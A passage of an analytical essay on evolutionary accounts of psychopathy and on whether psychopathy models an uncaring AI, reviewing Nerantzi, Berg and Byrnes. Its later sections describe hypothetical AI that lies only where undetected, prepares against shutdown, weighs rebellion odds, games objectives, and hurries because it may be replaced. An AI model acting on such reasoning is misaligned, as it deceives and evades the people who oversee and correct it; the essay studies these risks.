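The same balance would result if everyone fought one time in ten, so the game doesn't show that cheaters must be a separate type of person. Mealey proposed two types of sociopath. "Primary" sociopaths have an extreme genetic predisposition and should make up a small, steady share of every society and social class. "Secondary" sociopaths are less predisposed but turn to cheating after a disadvantaged upbringing, so their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions.

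Psychopathy is rare, as the theory predicts, but this only weakly supports the theory because a harmful disorder would be rare too. The predicted rate also depends on quantities that nobody has measured for human cheaters. The share of hawks equals the prize divided by the cost of injury, so with a prize of 2, raising the cost from 20 to 200 lowers the share from 10% to 1%. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic evidence. *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), a later commentary, argues that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well.

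In *Is it good to be bad?*, a review of the evolutionary evidence, Ene, Wong and Salali (2022) raise further problems with the theory. Biologists have found distinct cheating types in some fish and insects, such as bluegill sunfish, whose large males guard nests while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. However, there is little evidence of similar types in highly social species. Psychopathic traits also vary continuously, while the theory seems to require a separate class of cheaters. Mealey partly avoided this last objection by assuming a continuous genetic predisposition and counting only people at its extreme as primary sociopaths.

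### Why danger might favor haste

A second account comes from life history theory, which biologists developed to explain how organisms divide their time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Mice mature within weeks, have many young and die early, while elephants do the opposite. Some psychologists place individual people on a similar scale from "fast" to "slow". A fast strategy means pursuing mates and gain early, taking risks, favoring the short term and putting less effort into raising children.

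Peter Jonason and colleagues (2010) tested whether psychopathic people follow a fast life history strategy, using a 20-item questionnaire called the Mini-K. According to Ene and colleagues, people with more psychopathic traits gave answers typical of a fast strategy on risk-taking, discounting the future, and family and sexual relationships.

The basic argument is that danger makes delayed rewards less valuable. If the risk of death is a constant *m* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years to enjoy a reward is e^(−*mt*). A reward ten years away therefore keeps 82% of its value if the yearly risk is 2%, but only 37% if the risk is 10%.

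This makes some impatience reasonable, but it doesn't match the impatience that psychologists measure. Under a constant risk, preferences never reverse as time passes, so the argument can't explain why Cleckley's patients dropped their plans. The measured impatience is also too strong. The New Zealand prisoners described earlier wanted about eight times as much money to wait a year. The risk of death alone would justify that only if about 88% of them were going to die within the year.

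It is also unclear whether natural selection favors haste in dangerous places. Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020), in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, point out that a risk of death that is equal at every age has no direct effect on which traits selection favors. This is because in a growing population, a child born later counts for less, since other people's descendants have multiplied in the meantime.

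Suppose a population grows by 8% a year and the annual risk of death is 2%. A parent who delays a birth by ten years has an 82% chance of surviving to have the child, and because the population has grown, that child's share of it is 45% of what it would have been without the delay. The delayed birth is worth 82% × 45%, or 37%, of an immediate one. If the risk of death rises to 10% and birth rates stay the same, the population stops growing. The parent now has a 37% chance of surviving the ten years, but growth no longer shrinks the child's share, so the delayed birth is still worth 37% of an immediate one.

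Extra deaths among children strengthen selection for surviving into later life. This is a problem for the popular claim that a dangerous childhood should lead to short-term behavior. Danger can favor such behavior in other ways, for example if it kills mostly older adults.

### Partners, children and grandchildren

Whatever the theory, the strategy should show up in reproduction. People with more psychopathic traits do start having sex earlier, have more partners and prefer shorter relationships, according to the studies that Ene and colleagues review. In one of these studies, women watched videos of male students in a dating scenario and rated the more psychopathic men as more desirable. The lifestyle traits, such as impulsivity, predicted these ratings best. (Studies that use total PCL-R scores are partly circular here, since promiscuity and short marriages earn points.)

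Having many partners doesn't necessarily lead to many children, and studies that counted children disagree:

| People studied | Traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Male prisoners | Interpersonal | More children |
| Male prisoners | Affective and lifestyle | Fewer children, except that affective traits went with more children among men whose families had abused drugs or alcohol |
| Adults past reproductive age | Interpersonal | More children but fewer grandchildren |
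| A second sample past reproductive age | Emotional coldness, deceitfulness and recklessness | More children, mostly because of coldness |
| Men and women from the community | Total psychopathy | Fewer children |

The result for grandchildren matters because a strategy that produces many neglected children could still produce few grandchildren. Parents with more psychopathic traits rate their own parenting as worse, and so do others. Among divorced parents, those with more of these traits were less likely to pay child support.

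Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about the past. Contraception has made sex less likely to lead to children, and welfare systems now keep alive many children whose fathers don't support them. Men who have many brief relationships may also not know how many children they have.

### Harsh childhoods

If danger shifts people toward short-term behavior, those who grew up in harsh conditions should have more psychopathic traits. Long-term studies do link adult psychopathy to poor neighborhoods, parents with criminal records and very young mothers. One explanation, the adaptive calibration model, is that frequent stress early in life can weaken the body's stress response. The child is then less distressed by danger and disapproval, and finds it easier to take risks.

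Parents pass on genes as well as living conditions, so these links don't prove that hardship has an effect. Ene and colleagues describe a study of 561 adoptive families that separated the two influences. Children had more callous and unemotional traits at 27 months if their biological mothers, with whom they had no contact, reported more antisocial behavior. This link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave more positive reinforcement. Upbringing therefore seems to affect callousness, but the study doesn't show that callousness is a useful response to a bad upbringing.

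Twin studies are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation* (2019), Zietsch and Sidari cite an estimate that genes account for 65% of the differences between people on a fast–slow scale, and the home environment that twins share accounts for none. Twins share their parents' income, their neighborhood and usually the absence of a father. If these conditions set a person's strategy, they should make twins more alike than their genes do. (Conditions that affect each twin differently could still matter.)

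Mealey's secondary type also has little support. In *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) note that a hostile home predicts serious misconduct among young people in general, but not among those with strong callous and unemotional traits, who misbehave whatever their homes are like.

### Handedness and violence against relatives

Pullman and colleagues tried to determine whether psychopathy is a strategy or a disorder by looking for signs of disturbed brain development. One such sign is being left-handed or mixed-handed, which is more common in people with schizophrenia (*d* = 0.24). *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a similar result for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders as a group. If psychopathy is a disorder of this kind, psychopathic people should be less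 likely than others to be right-handed.

The meta-analysis combined 16 comparisons with 1,818 people. Positive values in the table mean that the more psychopathic group had more people who weren't right-handed.

| Comparison | People | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
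| Psychopathic and other mental health patients | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

None of the differences is reliable. Pullman and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the disorder account and partial support for the strategy account, but that overstates the evidence. The interval for the community samples includes 0.24, so a difference as large as the one in schizophrenia is still possible. The strategy account also predicted fewer left-handers among psychopathic offenders than among other offenders, many of whom have mental illnesses or early brain problems, but the analysis did not show this.

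Pullman and colleagues also report that offenders with more interpersonal and affective traits were more likely to be right-handed (*d* = −0.27), while those with more impulsive and antisocial traits were less likely to be (*d* = 0.16). Both intervals just include zero. The first figure comes from three studies with 206 men in total and excludes a fourth, with 420 men, as an outlier. Including that study changes the figure to +0.10.

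Evidence on other signs of disturbance favors the strategy account slightly more. In a 2001 study by Martin Lalumière and colleagues, offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer complications at birth and more symmetrical bodies, which suggests undisturbed growth.

Violence within families provides another test of whether psychopathy is an evolved strategy or a disorder. *Nepotistic patterns of violent psychopathy* explains that selection should favor exploiters who spare their kin, because relatives share genes, while a disorder might disrupt this restraint. In 400 case files of violent men, those higher in psychopathy had victims who were less closely related to them. In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013) defend this finding as evidence of a strategy.

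A simpler explanation is that psychopathic offenders commit more violence for gain, such as robbery, whose victims are usually strangers. Former partners and children of psychopathic men also report that the men bullied their children, broke promises to them and failed to provide for them, which is not how someone who favors his kin would behave.

### From species to individuals

Critics of the fast life history account doubt that its central idea, which biologists developed to compare species, applies to individuals. Zietsch and Sidari argue that selection can combine large bodies with devoted parenting in one species, and small bodies with brief parenting in another, because the two species don't interbreed. Within a species, each child receives a new mixture of its parents' genes, which breaks up combinations that worked well. In their simulations, even intense selection for particular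 combinations produced only weak correlations between traits influenced by many genes, and the correlations disappeared once the selection stopped.

Defenders can reply that individuals don't need different genes to follow different strategies. Everyone might inherit the same rule, such as "if childhood is dangerous, become bold and hasty". *Life History and Child Development* (2025) argues along these lines that principles drawn from comparing species can explain differences between people, because development responds to the environment. This avoids the problem of gene mixing, but it relies on effects of shared upbringing, for which twin studies provide little support. Zietsch and Sidari add that mathematical models often predict slower lives in harsh environments, or a mixture of fast and slow features.

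Nettle and Frankenhuis describe the psychological and biological theories as largely separate research programs with the same name. All 20 psychology papers they sampled mentioned a fast–slow scale, compared with two of 20 papers on other animals. Biologists test predictions with explicit mathematical models, while psychologists often call a trait "fast" because it correlates with other traits they already call fast. Zietsch and Sidari give the example of neuroticism. The theory describes fast people as bold and calm, yet researchers have counted worry as a fast trait because of its correlations. By this method, researchers could classify both fearless and anxious psychopaths as fast.

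The data don't clearly show a single scale either. A meta-analysis of other animals found an average correlation of only .06 between traits that the theory expects to go together. *The structure and invariance of human life history indicators* concludes that a single dimension is implausible in humans and that researchers should stop treating scores from questionnaires like the Mini-K as measures of life history speed. If so, Jonason's results would show that psychopathic traits accompany certain attitudes, but not that natural selection produced the combination.

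Del Giudice (2020), who supports the approach, acknowledges gaps in the theory about early experience but answers Zietsch and Sidari's criticisms point by point. Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues reanalyzed data on animals and human genetics and dispute four of Zietsch and Sidari's main claims. These replies may justify some uses of the theory. Applying it to psychopathy would still require building and testing a model in which callousness and impatience raise reproduction more together than separately.

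### Disorder and harmful mutations

Whether psychopathy counts as a disorder depends partly on its evolutionary history. *Is Psychopathy a Harmful Dysfunction?* (Jurjako, 2018) uses a definition under which a disorder requires a mental mechanism that fails to do what it evolved to do, and the failure must be harmful. If callousness evolved because it helped people exploit others, it would not be a disorder under this definition, however much damage it caused. Jurjako thinks there is a reasonable case for this.

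The main rival explanation is that psychopathy results from accumulated harmful mutations. Selection removes such mutations, but when thousands of genes influence a trait, it may never eliminate them all because new ones keep appearing. This would explain why psychopathy is partly heritable and persists without benefiting anyone. It could also explain why callousness and impulsivity often occur together, because a single mutation can disturb several traits.

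The two accounts make different genetic predictions. If cheating is advantageous while it is rare, selection should keep the gene variants behind it from disappearing, and many of them should be fairly common. Harmful mutations, however, should mostly be rare. Zietsch and Sidari report that rare variants disproportionately influence the complex human traits that geneticists have studied. This fits the mutation account, but the evidence isn't specific to psychopathy.

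The two halves of psychopathy may also have different origins. In a study of male prisoners, those with more lifestyle and antisocial traits had worse physical and mental health, while those with more interpersonal and affective traits had average or somewhat better health. Impulsive traits are also associated with poorer planning and weaker inhibition, as earlier sections described. If either half is a malfunction, it is more likely the impulsive one, which the strategy account was supposed to explain. The health findings aren't decisive, because a fast strategy would also sacrifice health for early reproduction.

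Glenn, Kurzban and Raine (2011) compared these theories in *Evolutionary Theory and Psychopathy* and found the evidence too weak to choose between them. Later studies have added the handedness results and data on how many children people with psychopathic traits have, but neither gives a clear answer.

### Reproductive success and personal success

Even if psychopathic impatience is an adaptation, it may not help the person who has it achieve their goals. A 40-year-old man in prison who has six children with four women and supports none of them may have left more descendants than his neighbors. But if he wanted a business and a home, he has failed, much as Cleckley's patients did.

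The strategic ability Mealey described would be limited. She thought sociopaths weigh costs and benefits accurately but make poor use of delayed consequences. Punishment would therefore deter them only if it were swift and predictable. For primary sociopaths, she suggested exciting, well-paid alternatives to crime, such as stunt work, car racing or hosting a talk show. She also expected them to do well with a series of new partners but badly at choosing someone to cooperate with for years.

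If selection did favor callousness and impatience together, it did so in human ancestors who lived in groups where word of a cheater could spread and who had a limited number of years to have children. A mind with a different history might have one trait without the other, so the pairing may be specific to evolved animals, and we can't assume an artificial agent would have it. The mutation account leads to the same conclusion, because it traces the pairing to how human genes affect human brains. But regardless of ancestry, anyone who exploits others and expects them to find out soon has little to gain by waiting.

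## Psychopathy as a model of an uncaring AI

Writers compare AI with psychopaths for at least three purposes. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) uses the comparison to clarify who is responsible for harm. *Computational signatures of psychopathy* (Cameron Berg, 2022) uses experiments on prisoners to suggest how to design safer AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes calls the superintelligent AI he expects a "sociopath", but he derives that prediction from how algorithms work. Evidence about real psychopaths therefore matters a good deal for Nerantzi's and Berg's purposes, but very little for Byrnes's.

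### Amoral calculators

Elina Nerantzi, a legal scholar, set out to take headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths" seriously. She calls both psychopaths and AI agents "amoral calculators". They lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but they can choose effective means to their ends. In one study she cites, some psychopaths explained that hitting a child to make her cry is wrong because it is "not socially acceptable", as if it were a breach of etiquette. An AI agent in customer service can likewise detect anger in a message and write a soothing reply without sharing the anger.

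Nerantzi uses "AI agents" in the standard textbook sense, to mean systems that choose whatever actions best achieve a goal people have assigned. If the goal is to win at chess, blackmailing the opponent is an available action unless something rules it out.

She restricts the claim about humans to "subclinical" psychopaths. These people score as high on Factor 1 as clinical psychopaths, but only mildly high on Factor 2. She describes them as strategic thinkers who lead fairly normal lives and often succeed in white-collar jobs, especially in finance.

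A few people like this have probably existed, and the murderer John Wayne Gacy may have been one, but nobody has shown that such people are typically good strategists. Nerantzi includes Babiak's study of managers among her sources for their success, but high scorers in that study presented themselves well and did their jobs badly. The eight who reached the cut-off also don't fit her definition very well. Babiak left out two items, so a man needed 27 of the remaining 36 points, at least 11 of them from outside Factor 1. The hedge fund managers who showed signs of psychopathy earned lower returns.

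Her evidence that psychopaths' rationality is intact is also insufficient. She points out that they are not delusional and that cognitive impairment is not a diagnostic criterion. But Cleckley's patients were not delusional either, and they still failed to take the steps needed to get what they said they wanted.

Nerantzi describes a businessman known as Elliot, whom a brain tumor and subsequent surgery left emotionally numb. He struggled to choose a date for a doctor's appointment, took irrational risks and became impatient for rewards. She uses the case to show that people need emotions to make decisions. Elliot lost far more than his moral emotions, so his case doesn't refute her, but it does suggest that in humans a loss of feeling can damage planning as well. A textbook AI agent doesn't use feelings to rank its options, so "amoral calculator" may describe the AI agent better than it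 describes the psychopath.

The legal question hardly depends on how rational real psychopaths are. Some philosophers think psychopaths are not morally responsible because they can't respond to moral reasons. Others think the ability to reason about one's actions is enough, and the current insanity defense does not excuse psychopaths. Most writers on AI deny that AI agents can be responsible, partly because AI agents lack moral emotions. It is inconsistent to blame the psychopath and excuse the AI without naming some other difference, such as consciousness, and this would be just as true if the psychopath were imaginary and perfectly rational.

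### Two lessons for designers

Berg's essay, which Byrnes criticized for its use of the word "deficit," draws its first lesson from the experiment in which men high in psychopathy seemed to take another person's viewpoint only when the task required it. Berg wants AI agents to always consider other people. Before acting, an agent would have to predict how each available action would affect the people involved and include those predictions in its decision. Berg sees inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique that infers people's goals from their behavior, as a starting point.

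Predicting effects on people is not the same as caring about them. Suppose an agent scores each action as

S = G + wE

where G is the gain for the agent's own goal, E is the effect on other people and w is the weight it gives them. A lie that gains the agent 10 points and costs a customer 30 scores 10 − 30w, while honesty scores zero. If w is zero, the agent lies, however accurately it has predicted the harm. It tells the truth only if w is greater than one third. Berg does say that the predictions must count in the decision, but the proposal is mostly about making sure that the agent calculates E. The harder problem is how to give it the right w, and how to define E so that the agent can't satisfy it in some perverse way.

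The second lesson comes from the experiments in which psychopathic offenders kept pressing for numbers that cost them points. Berg concludes that AI agents must be able to learn from punishment. (After the attempted replication, the evidence for that deficit is weaker than the essay assumes.)

It is unclear what this would mean for AI. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward, and a punishment is just a lower number. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding 100 points to every reward could turn every punishment into a reward without changing which plan is best. So an ordinary program of this kind has no separate response to punishment that could be missing. Berg acknowledges the awkward fit but expects a division between seeking and avoiding to emerge as AI agents take on many goals over long periods.

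Learning well from punishment could even make an uncaring agent more dangerous. If its developers penalize every lie they detect, it may learn to lie only where they won't detect it. The nervous, flexible psychopathic men who had avoided conviction are slight evidence that something similar happens in humans.

*Computational Dysfunction*, a preprint, applies the same two deficits to language models and treats failures such as bias amplification and emotional manipulation as "computational psychopathologies". The label adds little, because a model can learn bias directly from biased text, a process unrelated to how prisoners respond to losing points.

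### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this "by default", meaning unless someone invents techniques to prevent it.

Byrnes starts by arguing that an AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must be steering it toward actions that work. He thinks only two things can do this in practice. One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that would satisfy them. The other is imitation, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does it.

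Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human writing. Since most humans aren't ruthless, the models aren't ruthless by default either. But he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He therefore thinks superintelligence would have to come from consequentialism, either because someone adds much more of it to language models or because a different kind of AI replaces them. He expects what he calls "brain-like" AI to replace them.

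The last step is that consequentialist algorithms are ruthless unless their designers prevent it. They maximize the stated objective by any available means. The objective "it's good if the human is happy" can lead an algorithm to forcibly drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying".

A later essay, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), gives the example of a student who evolved programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program learned to win by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed.

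Such cases are good evidence that search algorithms ignore whatever a programmer forgot to put in the objective, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would pursue. One commenter on the February post objected that a planning agent maximizes its own internal estimate of value, which could be high for ideas such as obedience or keeping promises. The commenter conceded that a strong planner might find plans that score high on "obedience" without being obedient.

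Byrnes's July essay makes the argument depend less on perfect optimization. A ruthless agent can make mistakes and have inconsistent or complicated goals. It is ruthless because it has no concern of its own for whether people live. So the argument depends mainly on the claim that such concern won't appear unless someone designs it in.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since Byrnes thinks our brains are consequentialist too. He answers that evolution added social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two that he considers important. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think of a friend being happy. "Approval reward" makes it pleasant to think that people we like and admire approve of us, and it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. A powerful AI with sympathy alone would be dangerous because it might keep everyone drugged and blissful.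 Byrnes has no finished plan for building either drive into an AI.

If he is right about the brain, people high in psychopathy may be the closest natural example of a goal-seeking mind with weak social drives. But his argument would be just as strong or weak if psychopathy had never existed.

### Objections from readers

Some objections in the comments concern the choice between consequentialism and imitation. When a commenter asked why these should be the only two routes, Byrnes added conventional programming, though he doesn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He said he would probably have heard of any other promising approach, which is a reasonable guess about current research but doesn't prove that there are no others.

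Levoso objected that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on top of imitation. A language model might become consequentialist while keeping the human-like goals it started with. Levoso also pointed out that humans invent things, so a very good imitation of humans should be able to as well.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He asked whether they would produce new sciences and industries, as humans did with no outside help. He thinks they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, because otherwise errors would build up. That selection would have to depend on results. As the models learned more from it, the original human text would influence them less, and their niceness would fade as a result.

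Another commenter thought developers could prevent this by continuing to train the model's character throughout, and gave better than even odds that the result would be "nice AIs". People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which can reinforce those values. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it offers a way for good values to last without anyone first having to understand human social drives. It still depends on the character training keeping up with everything else the model learns.

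Some commenters thought real concern might work better than pretense, because people are good at spotting fakes and keeping track of both the truth and a false story is hard. Byrnes thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it. The evidence from humans is mixed. Strangers are poor at catching lies, but the callous managers in Babiak's study did not win over their coworkers.

Others expected customers to reject badly behaved AI, so that developers would learn to fix it as they went. Byrnes replied in a July essay that developers have so far fixed such behavior mostly by blocking each exploit as they find it. This works for a game-playing program, but not for one that can anticipate being blocked.

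### Language models and new mathematics

Events since February have tested Byrnes's claim that language models can't get far beyond human knowledge. He admitted in an interview around that time with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he was somewhat surprised by how powerful the models had become. He still thought they struggled more the further a task was from their training data.

On August 1, Willison (2026) described an unreleased OpenAI model's solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. No one had made progress on the main question in each problem for at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000. In September, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, 10,000 AI agents working under mathematicians at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This settled one of the six Millennium Prize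 problems still open.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models do poorly on unfamiliar problems, at least in fields where a proof can settle a question. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumors about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denies. The results don't refute the claim about the sealed world, because the agents started from a famous question and concepts that humans had developed, and didn't have to invent the study of fluids. Kakaes also credits a long research program with making the proof possible. But AI could transform science without ever passing a test as demanding as the sealed world.

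It is also unclear how much of this ability came from imitation. Byrnes told one commenter that he might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the underlying imitation model would almost never reach. If imitation explains the proofs, it can do more than he thought. If reinforcement learning does, his argument implies that the models should be getting more ruthless, which developers can test.

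He defended his view again in July, before the Navier–Stokes proof, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One of his reasons is that a model learns something from every word it imitates, while reinforcement learning needs far more text to teach it anything new. Enough computing power could make up for this inefficiency.

### Six differences

Even if Byrnes is right and someone builds a capable agent that doesn't care about people, psychopaths would be a poor guide to its behavior in several respects. The comparison understates the danger in some of these respects and overstates it in others.

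**Impatience** makes psychopathy understate the danger, because an uncaring AI need not be impatient. In reinforcement learning, the designer sets an agent's patience through the discount factor, γ. A reward *n* steps away keeps γⁿ of its value, so a reward 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing with a γ of 0.99 but keeps about 90% of its value with a γ of 0.9999. This discounting also doesn't produce the preference reversals that make impatient people drop their plans. Designers could make agents shortsighted for safety, but Byrnes expects them to keep working until they have AI that can pursue long-term goals.

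**Fearlessness** in psychopathy can make an uncaring AI seem either more or less dangerous than it is. People high in psychopathy sometimes overlook a danger while they pursue a reward, but an AI agent doesn't need fear to avoid danger. Byrnes compares an agent that prepares for humans trying to shut it down to a person who takes an umbrella because it might rain. If AI is cautious in this way, it is more dangerous than the comparison with psychopathy suggests.

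But designers might also make an agent strongly averse to risk. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* recommended this, drawing on a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Suppose *x* dollars are worth 1 − e^(−*x*/100) to an agent, so no sum is worth more than 1. A guaranteed $500 is worth 0.993. A rebellion that wins everything or nothing is worth its chance of success, so the agent would rebel only if that chance were above 99.3%. Such an agent would be easier to deter than a reckless human, unless it was almost certain to win. Byrnes also worries that it would earn its $500 by giving advice that only sounds good.

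**The need for stimulation** leads some psychopathic people to steal things they don't want and to walk out of jobs. An AI agent has no such need unless its designers reward it for seeking novelty, as some do. An uncaring AI would therefore do less pointless harm than the psychopathy model predicts, and it could keep working longer at dull tasks, such as checking thousands of computers for a weakness.

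Many callous people eventually come to ruin because they depend on others and run out of friends, employers and lenders. For now, AI depends on people even more. Humans supply its electricity and hardware, can test the same model thousands of times, and can sometimes examine its internal workings. While that lasts, the comparison with psychopathy makes AI look more dangerous than it is. This could reverse if AI systems became able to run the world without people. Byrnes points out that they could also cooperate without kindness, as copies of the same system or by jointly designing a successor. He is unsure whether even ordinary human decency depends on some small chance of getting caught. If it does, copying human social drives into a very powerful AI might not be enough to make it behave decently.

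**Lifespan** matters less than one might expect, because developers often replace their models. A computer program can last indefinitely, while a person has only a few decades to enjoy what they gain by exploiting others. But an agent with a 10% chance of being replaced each month has only a 28% chance of surviving a year, which gives it a reason to hurry. An agent whose goals don't depend on its own survival, however, could wait much longer than any human if a copy or successor could finish the job. In that case, the comparison with psychopathy would understate the danger.

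**Range of ability** is probably the most important difference. The most gifted human psychopath is still only one person, whereas Byrnes argues that anyone who could build one AI with the abilities of a great scientist could soon run a million cooperating copies. He also calculates that 100 AIs as good at business as Jeff Bezos, who made $250 billion, could in principle earn $25 trillion. That figure is too high if they compete for the same customers, but many copies could still do far more than one person. As a model, psychopathy therefore greatly understates the danger from such systems, though it overstates the danger from weak ones such as a tic-tac-toe program, which is indifferent to human life but can't hurt anyone.

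### A category drawn among humans

A more basic objection to the comparison is that whatever links the traits of psychopathy may be specific to humans, since psychologists developed the concept by studying how people differ from one another. A designer could combine a lack of concern with any degree of self-control, so we could infer almost nothing from an AI's callousness about whether it is also impulsive or charming.

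A lack of guilt can also mean different things in a psychopath and an AI. Nerantzi notes that psychopaths are sentient and could in principle feel guilt, while there is not enough evidence that AI is sentient. AI systems also differ from one another far more than people do. Byrnes himself says that a route-finding algorithm and a language model are both "AI" in roughly the sense that a frogfish and a human are both animals.

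Some critics doubt that psychopathy works as a category even for people. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* quotes one of them, Larsen, who calls it a "zombie idea" that survives although it should have been abandoned. His example is Ted Bundy. According to Larsen, Bundy was a socially awkward man with delusions, low self-esteem and a history of substance misuse, rather than a cool, normal-seeming predator.

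This objection defeats any attempt to transfer the whole group of traits to AI, but not a claim about one property, such as that an agent with no concern for people will harm them when that helps it reach its goal. Byrnes's prediction is a claim about one property. He could replace "sociopath" with "indifferent optimizer" throughout without weakening it. "Sociopath" is more vivid, but it may mislead readers into expecting malice or a desire for power for its own sake.

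### Making a model callous

Experiments on AI could help show whether indifference itself changes what a mind can do, which psychologists can't settle by studying people. Research described by USC Dornsife prompted released models to be more or less prosocial. One of the researchers, Lulla, found that strongly prosocial prompts made a model roughly neutral and less empathetic than one might expect. But a prompt doesn't retrain a model, and these models presumably already had safeguards, so this reveals little about how callousness affects ability. A better experiment would train copies of one model to give different weights to other people's interests, then compare how well they plan, wait and persuade. It would also need a copy trained in some unrelated habit, to show the effects of retraining alone. Language models are trained on many stories about brilliant, heartless villains, so the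 researchers would have to check whether a copy trained to be callous was acting clever or reckless only in imitation of them.
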